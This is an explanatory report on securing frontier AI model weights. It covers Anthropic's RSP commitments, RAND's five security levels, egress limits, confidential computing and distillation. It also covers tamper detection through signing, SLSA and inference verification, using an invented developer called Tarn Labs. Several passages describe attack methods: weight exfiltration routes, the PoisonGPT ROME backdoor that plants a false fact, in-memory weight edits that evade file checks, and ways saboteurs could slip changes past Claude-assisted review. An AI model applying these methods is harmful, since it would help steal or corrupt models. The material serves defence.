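### What Anthropic did and did not promise

Anthropic built its version to meet AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the company's set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, these protections were meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, most insiders without access to the weights, and state hackers who attack many targets with known techniques. The policy did not include states that target Anthropic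 specifically, or about ten other groups with resources comparable to a state's.

The policy also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined as insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anyone who can file a request under two-party control so falls outside the standard. The control may still stop some of them, but Anthropic did not promise that it would. Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Some critics suspected that Anthropic could not have met the earlier wording, although outsiders had no way to check.

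Six months later the wording led to a public dispute. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. Anthropic runs its models in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A senior executive at one of those companies could order a team to take the weights, and the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Anthropic acknowledges in its own research that protecting a computer's memory from someone with that access is extremely difficult. Approval rules for Anthropic's staff would not stop such a team, because it would not need to file a request.

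Habryka did not think such a theft likely. He guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attacker without making an exception for the members of that class with the best access.

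Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception. He said he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their customers, and said his main worry about models this capable was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

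Much of the argument was then about whether a cloud company's staff can be "insiders". Karnofsky thought so, and cited a US government definition of insider threats. Habryka answered that almost everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own employees. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers would expect. Karnofsky said he had been thinking only of people with authorized access to the weights, and that he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems. He later wrote that he considered partners' staff with physical access but no authorization to be in scope, and that he believed Anthropic was well protected against them.

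Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic put its definition of sophisticated insiders in a note to the words "internal employees", which is an odd place to exclude the staff of another company. He has less evidence on the facts, because he inferred weak protection from the number of places where Claude was available and from normal practice in data centres, without knowing what Anthropic had arranged there. Anthropic had reported that partners must match its controls, including MFA, protection against insiders and approval of access for model deployments. But it published nothing that would let outsiders test this, so it has not been established whether Anthropic breached the policy or complied with it.

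The stakes were higher under that policy than they would be now. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026.

### Promises, recommendations and practice

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, now separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which cover access to model weights, though the details may change. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems.

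Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further than its current controls. Once AI can automate most AI research, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could do little to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require technical limits on everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations if its competitors do not.

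Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that two-party control applied to any employee who needed access to the weights. In the same report, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do. It did not say whether two-party control was among the controls with exceptions, or how many exceptions there were. A single forgotten account with direct access could let someone reach the weights without a second person's approval. An outside audit that counted such exceptions would be more informative than another description of the rule.

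Other developers have published less than Anthropic about who can reach their weights. OpenAI came closest in June 2024, when it reported that access to storage holding sensitive weights in its research systems required more than one person's approval and expired after a set time. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommended security levels from RAND's scale as targets for different model capabilities, but did not describe how staff get access. Meta promised in February 2025 to restrict models it judged high-risk to a core research team, and those it judged critical to a small number of experts. xAI claimed in August 2025 that its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing, but gave little detail on how. The companies may have changed their rules since. Outsiders can tell from these statements that OpenAI and Anthropic had each adopted some form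 of multi-person approval, but not whose version was harder to get around.

### Delays and emergencies

Anthropic conceded in 2023 that security can interfere with productivity, though it thought developers could find ways to limit the effect. Suppose fifty researchers at Tarn each need the weights twice a week for 48 weeks a year and wait 20 minutes for each approval. That makes 4,800 requests and 1,600 hours of waiting, roughly one person's working year. Tarn can tolerate that delay, but the approvers are a bigger concern. They face about 20 requests every working day, nearly all legitimate, and will soon stop reading them carefully.

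The best remedy is to reduce the number of requests. Tarn can extend its answers-only interface so that researchers can also change the model's settings and see its internal calculations without opening the files. If this removes nine requests in ten, approvers see about two a day and can ask questions. Making each approval last longer would also reduce the number, but an intruder who takes over an account during a two-week approval has access until it expires.

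If the model fails at three in the morning and the only approver is asleep, engineers will want a way around the two-person rule, and an informal workaround is likely to outlast the emergency. Tarn can keep approvers on call in different time zones, as companies do with repair staff. It also needs a plan for when the approval system fails. Many companies keep an emergency account for this, with a locked-away credential and an alarm that alerts several people whenever anyone uses it. An attacker might cause an outage to get that account opened, so Tarn should review every use, even when the emergency was real.

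The emergency credential can require two people as well. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people so that any group of a chosen size can recover it. For a group of two, Tarn treats the credential as a number s, picks a random number a, and gives each custodian one point on the line y = s + ax. If s is 7 and a is 3, one custodian holds the point (1, 10) and another holds (2, 13). The line through both points crosses the vertical axis at 7, which is the credential. One point alone fits a line through any value of s, so a single custodian learns nothing about the credential. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, which makes this exactly true.) Tarn can give points to five custodians in different places and needs to reach only two. Once two custodians have combined their points, anyone who has seen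 the credential could use it alone, so Tarn has to replace it as soon as the emergency ends.

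## The 2024 security levels and what strong logins and sound code leave open

Two-person approval can stop a thief with one stolen account from taking the weights, but an intelligence service might recruit both people or bypass them by tampering with the hardware. RAND tried to match the five security levels in its 2024 study to attackers across this range.

### Attackers, methods and scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts to help it sort attacks into five grades, based on the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level is the protection a system needs against the matching grade of attack. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider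 threats.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
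| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Source: RAND.*

An insider has far fewer resources than a crime syndicate, but RAND put them in the same grade because defending against either takes a similar investment.

The study lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Four are digital: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and recruiting or coercing people. For each method and grade of attacker, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent).

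| Method | Amateurs | Opportunists | Syndicates, insiders | States, standard | States, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws in access-control code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribery and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

*A selection of the feasibility scores. Source: RAND.*

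RAND collected initial estimates from experts, sent them tentative scores for comment, and then brought them together in workshops. The final scores are judgements of where opinion centred rather than calculated averages, because some experts gave only ranges or remarks and most commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND disregarded any claim that a group could not carry out an attack if members of that group had already done so.

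The scores assume a victim with roughly SL1 protection, so they describe attacks on an ordinary technology company. Deceiving staff gets the top score when the attacker is a crime syndicate, but a company that requires security keys everywhere would be much harder to enter that way. An attack also counts as successful if it only brings the thief closer to the weights.

A low score can still leave a substantial risk. RAND treated a method as infeasible for attackers who scored 1 and generally left the defence against it to a higher security level, yet a score of 1 allows a success rate of up to 20 per cent. If ten criminal groups each have an independent 15 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the total risk, but its scores don't account for this.

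The experts agreed far more about amateurs and criminals than about states. They gave similar answers on ordinary hacking, but differed widely on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's radio emissions, and on who has a ready stock of zero-days. Most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

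### Up the five levels

SL1, the lowest level, requires MFA for every device and account with sensitive access, though a code from a text message or an app is enough. The company also relies on commercial security products, because at this stage anything it developed itself would be more likely to add flaws than to remove them. RAND considers SL1 unreliable against all but the most trivial attackers.

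SL2 requires security keys for sensitive actions, such as reading the weights directly or changing code that can reach them. An employee must use the key for each such action or have used it within a short period, such as the last 60 seconds. The developer also follows the SSDF, keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, and has outsiders test its defences. Most of the work at SL2 is applying known good practice everywhere. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached SL2.

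SL3 covers insiders and introduces two-party control. At least two people must approve each change to sensitive code, and several, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights. Authorized staff work through an interface that makes copying difficult. The interface's code should be as small as possible, because a persistent attacker will eventually find a flaw in a large program. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said of such attackers that "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning whatever they can reach is already a weakness.

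Even a function that returns a single weight can make an interface unsafe, because an engineer could call it for every weight in turn. Many common tools for debugging models and studying their internals give full access to the weights, so a developer at SL3 would have to replace those tools or confine them to an isolated room.

SL4 assumes attackers with many zero-days and techniques that may be years ahead of public knowledge. The developer therefore stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. Low-bandwidth cables limit how much data can leave, and the weights connect to the outside through simple chips that cannot run arbitrary programs. Changes to the interface code wait at least 24 hours for approval, so intruders who take over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. SL4 adds confidential computing, which protects weights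 while a chip is using them.

At SL5, the weights used for training and research stay on a network with no outside connection. Several people must approve any data that leaves, and the total can't exceed 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, Tarn's two terabytes of weights would take 40 months to leave. For serving customers, RAND proposes sealed devices that can run and adjust a model but have no way to output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Nobody may work on SL5 systems alone, and lost keys can't be recovered, because a recovery procedure would give attackers another way in. If the service fails, the developer must leave it down rather than break a security rule to repair it.

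RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it should hold after all the others have failed. If each layer had an independent 20 per cent chance of failing, two would both fail 4 per cent of the time, four would all fail 0.16 per cent of the time, and eight about 0.0003 per cent. Real data centres are unlikely to do that well, because their layers share staff, suppliers and buildings.

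### Why the early measures stay necessary

The levels are cumulative because a state can use every method that a criminal can, and it has no reason to use a valuable zero-day when a stolen password will work. A developer that bought sealed SL5 hardware but let administrators log in with text-message codes would still be vulnerable to opportunists.

Strong logins and sound code mainly address the four digital categories, which contain 15 of the 38 methods. On a generous count, they also address three others: flaws in AI software, model inputs that cause a program to run code, and flawed third-party code. That leaves 20 methods, including bribery, planted job candidates, wiretaps and tampered equipment. The count does not measure risk, since most attackers use the digital methods. But RAND identified eight methods that were probably feasible only for states, and a developer could have excellent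 defences against criminals without having considered any of those eight.

States also pay less for each attack than the market price of their tools suggests. In RAND's example, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency that already has one can reuse it against another target at little extra cost.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast data may leave the systems that hold the weights. If hardware enforces the cap, it can keep working after an intruder has defeated the logins and the software inside. The shortest time for a theft over the network is

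time = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

Copying out Tarn's two terabytes (16 trillion bits) would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, compared with about 18.5 days under Tarn's cap of 10 megabits per second. If Tarn has a 10 per cent chance each day of noticing the theft, the thief has only a 14 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed at the slower rate, but would almost certainly succeed at the faster one.

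Tarn can serve some customers under such a cap because text is small. A reader who receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 1,600 bits per second, so 10 megabits per second is enough for about 6,000 readers at once. A million readers at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and an intruder could copy out the weights at that rate in under three hours. Tarn could divide the readers among 160 clusters, each with its own copy of the model and its own cap, but an intruder who controlled all 160 could copy a different piece of the weights from each and have the full set in the same time.

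RAND's example for SL4 is far stricter, capping the total data that leaves a protected system in a year at about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For Tarn that is 100 gigabytes, or roughly 25 kilobits per second, enough for about 16 readers. Tarn would need more than 60,000 separately capped copies to serve a million people. A cap this tight suits a research system but would severely restrict a popular product, which may explain why the experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. RAND wanted more research on where to set the threshold.

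*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that compressing a model's weights shortens the time needed to steal them. Developers should therefore set their limits with a wide margin. The paper examines three defences: making the weights harder to compress, changing them while a slow theft is under way, and hiding a forensic watermark in them, a pattern that identifies the source of a copy. Brown and colleagues judge the watermark most promising because it is cheap and reasonably robust. However, it helps only after the theft, and only if the owner can examine the stolen copy, which a state running the model in secret is unlikely to allow.

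### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage and as they cross a network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are decrypted. The chip sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and generates a key that never leaves it. Only code that the developer has reviewed and signed may run there. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answer. In principle, even an administrator at the cloud company that owns the machine could not read the weights, which would address much of Habryka's worry about Anthropic's partners.

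The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in mid-2024 RAND thought the versions for AI chips might not be ready for production, and they did not protect against physical attacks. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that the technology encrypts data on its way to the AI chip and keeps unauthorized programs out of the chip's memory. The weights in that memory are not encrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow, so someone who can probe the hardware might still read them. The protection also adds a delay of about 10 to 20 per cent, and most models run without it.

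Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the chip's memory so that a thief who copies the raw contents cannot easily reassemble the model. They describe this as a way to make theft harder, and it would not stop an attacker who controls the server's operating system.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations to rank what the field should do next. Respondents ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth. RAND had recommended both two years earlier, but the module still had to be designed and built.

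### Ideas that people carry in their heads

None of these measures stops an employee from revealing a training method in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in July, considers how to protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a thief who gained two years' worth of ideas would need only an eighth of the computing for the same performance, because two years contain three halvings.

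Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen idea is useful only to those with chips, data and skilled engineers. But a company that has these can apply the idea to every model it builds afterwards, so a state with its own AI industry might prefer to steal ideas rather than weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of stealing AI models. Most come from the 2024 study, but six are new, including getting an employee to reveal information in conversation, learning from former staff, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 participating experts worried most about information leaking through people, including through careless remarks at conferences. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed credentials. Their scores are cruder than those of 2024. Each expert judged feasibility on a two-point scale,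 and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, so a high score mainly shows wide agreement that an attack is feasible.

MFA and the other basics still come first, because many ideas are written down in code and documents. Beyond them, the main defence is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second of the study's five levels, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee can reach only one area. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and researchers might have to accept travel restrictions and live on site.

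Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so strict compartments would slow the work they are supposed to protect. The experts generally accepted that the ideas had both benefits and drawbacks, but disagreed about whether they were worth adopting. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielding against radio emissions essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or good value.

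### Imitation through ordinary queries

In September 2026, as Rozen and Vicens reported, US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distillation, which needs only a model's answers. Strong logins do not prevent this, because a company copying the model can open accounts like any other customer. Secure code does not prevent it either, because the model is working as its programmers intended.

Suppose a copier wants ten million answers from Tarn's model, each 500 tokens long. Using 1,000 accounts over 100 days, the copier would need 100 answers per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might request. The answers total about 20 gigabytes, or 1 per cent of the size of the weights. At Tarn's cap of 10 megabits per second, the copier could download them all in less than five hours.

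RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, and its SL3 measures against distillation resemble fraud detection. The developer limits the queries from each account, looks for unusual patterns across many accounts, and blocks those that seem to be collecting training data. Identity checks make it harder to open 1,000 accounts. These measures each inconvenience some honest customers, and a patient copier can stay below any fixed limit. Even so, a distilled model usually falls short of the original, particularly on subjects that the queries did not cover.

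### Can anyone protect a model from a state?

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It believed that no developer could use off-the-shelf products and standard methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. But it also left out measures that needed new research or might never work, so on this view SL5 is an engineering project that nobody has finished.

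The SL5 Task Force, a project at a US non-profit organisation, wants to finish it. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the group, argued for starting immediately in a May 2025 talk. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said the aim was to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. She thought AI might match human abilities in under two years, while SL5 requires rebuilding infrastructure on a massive scale, so a developer that waits until its model is clearly dangerous could not build the protection in time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that specialized buildings, staff vetting and separate supply chains can take years.

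Thiergart also answered the objection that secrecy will matter less once China has equally good models. She argued that a rival that had caught up would have more reason to sabotage American training runs, and that even a short interruption could be decisive if AI were speeding up its own development. This argument depends on her expectation of very rapid progress, but it shows that SL5 is useful for more than keeping weights secret.

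She acknowledged several obstacles: many of the industry's engineers are not US citizens, government clearances take too long, and compartments as strict as those in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. She also listed as an open question whether a developer could serve customers at all under SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, chip providers and national security leaders, who are preparing a technical roadmap and a standard.

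Some of RAND's own experts thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A model in use has to exist in readable form on some chip, people have to maintain the machines, and the model's answers have to leave the system. A state with a thousand specialists and several years needs to find only one weakness in any of this. Even RAND's "completely isolated network" permits outside connections for uses critical to production, and commercial pressure tends to add more of these exceptions. Other experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker.

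The Stuxnet malware lends the sceptics some support, since it reached the computers that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges even though they were kept off the internet. But isolation makes stealing weights much harder, because a thief has to get terabytes out, while Stuxnet only had to get a small program in. Isolation is therefore likely to protect the secrecy of weights better than their integrity, since an attacker can alter a model with very little data.

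Sceptics have a strong case against any promise of perfect security, but a weaker one against trying to protect models. By RAND's definitions, the leading states can mount more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A defence that only a top-priority operation could defeat would therefore protect most developers most of the time. RAND also assumes that the attacker is foreign. A developer would find it much harder to resist its own government, which can use legal powers and send people to the building.

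Standards bodies have begun to address the subject. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks by Thiergart on SL5 rules for data centres and by Jair Aguirre of RAND on an SL3 standard. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published the same month, analyses threats to data centres built for AI and gaps in their security.

### Anthropic's isolated network

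Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is the most detailed published account of a developer trying to work this way. It records that by April 2026 the company had begun two ambitious research projects, one on an isolated research environment and one on checking that a model's outputs come from the right weights. In May the company moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It also reported that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

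On 19 October Anthropic announced that it had broadly met the goal. It had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security rules and run real work on them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had not focused on physical protection of the same standard. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to implement them, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments soon.

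This is progress on whether researchers can work in isolation, and the result seems less discouraging than Anthropic expected in May. It provides little evidence on whether the isolation would stop a state, because an attacker could exploit the missing physical protection. The update also included no figure for lost productivity, so other developers cannot use it to estimate how much they would lose. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

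### Where the companies stand

No frontier developer is known to have published an independent rating of its security on RAND's scale. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures and others were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate because companies do not publish the information. The estimate is now 18 months old, and she leads a project that aims to raise security levels, though she also works with many of the people who would know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer a looser guess about the protection of ideas, that most frontier developers may already have many of the measures in the first two levels.

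A company can adopt many SL3 measures and still miss part of SL2. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, companies have 21 days to install security updates on production systems, yet OpenAI's forum went about a year without the fix for its image tool. Nothing public suggests that this flaw exposed the weights. But a level describes the whole system around the weights, so an outsider cannot tell which level a company has reached just from knowing which measures it has adopted.

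## Detecting altered code, weights and outputs

Egress limits do not prevent sabotage of the model at Tarn Labs, the invented developer. A thief has to move two terabytes out of the company, but a saboteur may only have to change one line of training code or a few thousand weights. Restricting who can read the weights helps only partly, because many more engineers can change the code that produces them. Tarn therefore needs ways to detect such changes.

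### One false fact

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, of the startup Mithril Security, showed in *PoisonGPT* how normal an altered model can seem. They took GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI with six billion weights, and used a published editing method called ROME to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

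ROME changes a single grid of weights, W, in one of the model's middle layers. It calculates two lists of numbers, u and v, and adds their product:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

In GPT-J the lists have 4,096 and 16,384 entries. At two bytes per number, 41 kilobytes describe the whole edit to a 12-gigabyte model.

Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1 per cent. This is weak evidence that the edit had no other effects, since ToxiGen does not test knowledge of space travel. The small difference does show why general tests are a poor defence. If one question in a million triggers a false answer, a test with 10,000 random questions has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. The demonstration is weaker evidence of how many people would have downloaded the model by mistake, because the page warned visitors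 that it was not the real EleutherAI, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but did not warn them that the model was rigged.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

Comparing the edited file with the original would have exposed the change at once, and hashes make this comparison easy. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a value of 64 characters, and even the smallest change produces a completely different value. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Finding a second file with a given hash by trial and error would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts, and nobody has published a practical shortcut. Tarn can therefore check that two copies of its weights match by comparing their 64-character hashes.

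This works only if Tarn has the right hash to compare with. An intruder who replaces a file can often replace a hash stored beside it as well. A digital signature solves this problem with the same kind of key pair as a security key. Tarn's training system calculates

signature = Sign(private key, SHA-256(file))

and any machine with the public key can check the result. The intruder can calculate the hash of an altered file but can't sign it without the private key.

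The machine also has to know whose signature to expect. PoisonGPT could have carried a perfectly valid signature from EleuterAI.

Anyone who gets the private key can sign whatever they like. Tarn should keep it in a hardware module that signs on request and never releases the key, and restrict who can request signatures. The key must also be long enough. RSA, a widely used signature method, publishes the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Finding them is easy for 3,233 (53 × 61), but for decades it has been too hard for numbers hundreds of digits long.

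In 2020 the largest publicly factored RSA challenge number was 829 bits long. By September 2026 the record was 896 bits, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. NIST has disallowed 1,024-bit keys for new signatures since 2014. By the standard formula for the factoring method's running time, a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number tens of billions of times as much. Tarn should replace any 1,024-bit keys left in old tools, but it has no reason to abandon signatures.

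### From a code change to a finished program

Suppose an engineer at Tarn changes the code that will train the next model. The engineer saves the change as a commit, an entry in the code's history, and signs it with a private key. Each commit includes the hash of the one before, so nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. If an intruder controls the server that stores the code but has no engineer's key, the intruder's commits will fail the signature check. A harmful change will still pass if an engineer signs it, or if malware on the engineer's laptop does.

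The server then holds the change until a second person approves it. This can stop a lone saboteur or someone using a stolen account, provided the reviewer understands what the change does. The approval has to apply to one exact version, identified by its hash, or the author could add a harmful line afterwards.

In May 2025 Anthropic described such controls for repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. It added extra reviews, required signed commits, and assigned critical parts of the code to particular teams. To keep engineers productive, it used Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. Claude also sped up re-reviews of minor updates to changes that had already passed.

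This lets human reviewers focus on the changes that need their attention, but saboteurs could exploit it. A saboteur could get an innocent change approved, then put the harmful line in the minor update. They could also test different versions on Claude through an ordinary account until one seemed likely to pass. Anthropic did not publish a measurement of how often Claude misses deliberately hidden flaws, which would be the most useful evidence about this arrangement.

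Once reviewers approve code, a build system turns it into the programs that Tarn runs. An intruder in the build system can add code that no reviewer sees. Russian state hackers did this to the software company SolarWinds in 2020, and about 18,000 customers installed the altered product. The following year, Google started Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework to address such attacks. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, now runs it. Under SLSA, the build system produces provenance, a record of which source code it used, how it built the program and the hash of the result.

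| SLSA build level | Requirement | What it helps to expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces provenance | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the provenance | Changes to the program after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of its reach | Most tampering during the build |

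At SLSA level 1, an attacker can forge the record. Even level 3 does not show that the source code is harmless. A later version of SLSA added a separate scale for source code, and its top level requires review by two people. Anthropic reported using SLSA for its build pipeline but did not specify a level.

Training is also a kind of build. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, list its inputs as datasets, code, software frameworks and sometimes an earlier model, and consider the risks mostly the same as for other software. Tarn can check an ordinary program by building it twice on separate systems and comparing the hashes, but this check is unavailable for a trained model. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in the hardware and software makes it practically impossible to produce identical weights twice, and that repeating the training would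 often cost too much anyway. Tarn therefore has to get a trustworthy record of the training the first time.

### Signing the weights and checking them

A large model consists of many files, and an attacker could combine genuine files in a harmful way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format for signing a model's files together. The signing tool lists every file with its hash and signs the list, which can include settings files and datasets as well as weights. If someone changes, removes or swaps a listed file, the check fails. Signing the settings files matters because, as the flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library showed, a settings file can make a program download code.

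A valid signature does not show that a model is current. An intruder could restore last year's version, whose signature is still valid, to bring back a fault that Tarn has since fixed. Tarn's servers should therefore require a particular version as well as a valid signature.

Maruseac and colleagues recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature every time someone uploads, deploys or builds on the model. For the check, 64 machines can hash all of Tarn's weights in about 31 seconds if each loads an equal share and hashes a gigabyte per second. Each machine should hash the same copy it loads into memory. If it checks the file and then reads it again from shared storage, an attacker can swap the file between the two reads.

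The chip maker NVIDIA adopted signing early. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs them just before publication, so the signature does not rule out tampering between training and signing. NVIDIA also tells users to download the public certificate from NGC. Someone who controlled NGC could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so it is safer to get the certificate once and keep it.

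OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. Kaggle signed each model automatically on upload, using the uploader's account identity. This is convenient, but anyone using a stolen account would also get a valid signature.

Kaggle's prototype used Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, so a rogue employee cannot secretly release a model in the company's name. The log is only useful if the company watches it for unexpected signatures.

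None of this protects the weights after loading. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) reproduced the PoisonGPT edit on a small model by hiding it in a software library. The library altered the weights in the chip's memory when the model started but left the file on disk unchanged, so a check of that file would have passed. The researchers work for Stealthium, which sells a tool to detect such changes, but the gap they demonstrate is real. Tarn can narrow it by requiring signatures on every library the server loads.

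### Checking the answers

Tarn can also check the server's outputs. Inference verification tests whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, usually by repeating the calculation on a more trusted machine.

This is harder than it sounds because models choose their words partly at random. At each step the model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The server adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

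token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The noise comes from a starting number called the seed, so a second machine with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. The second machine can process a finished answer all at once, which is several times faster than generating it.

The match is not perfect, because computers round their results and different chips add numbers in different orders. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers even without random noise. The paper proposes measuring how far apart the totals are. Suppose the trusted machine calculates 7.31 for "river", 7.30 for "stream" and 4.10 for "desert". If the server sent "stream", the gap is 0.01 and rounding is a likely explanation, but if it sent "desert", the gap is 3.21 and something is wrong.

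More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in experiments by Karvonen and colleagues. By averaging the gaps over 300 tokens, they could distinguish almost perfectly between a normal model and one with its weights compressed to four bits each. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. When they allowed for different types of chip, their main measure did not reliably detect a small increase in temperature on one of the three models.

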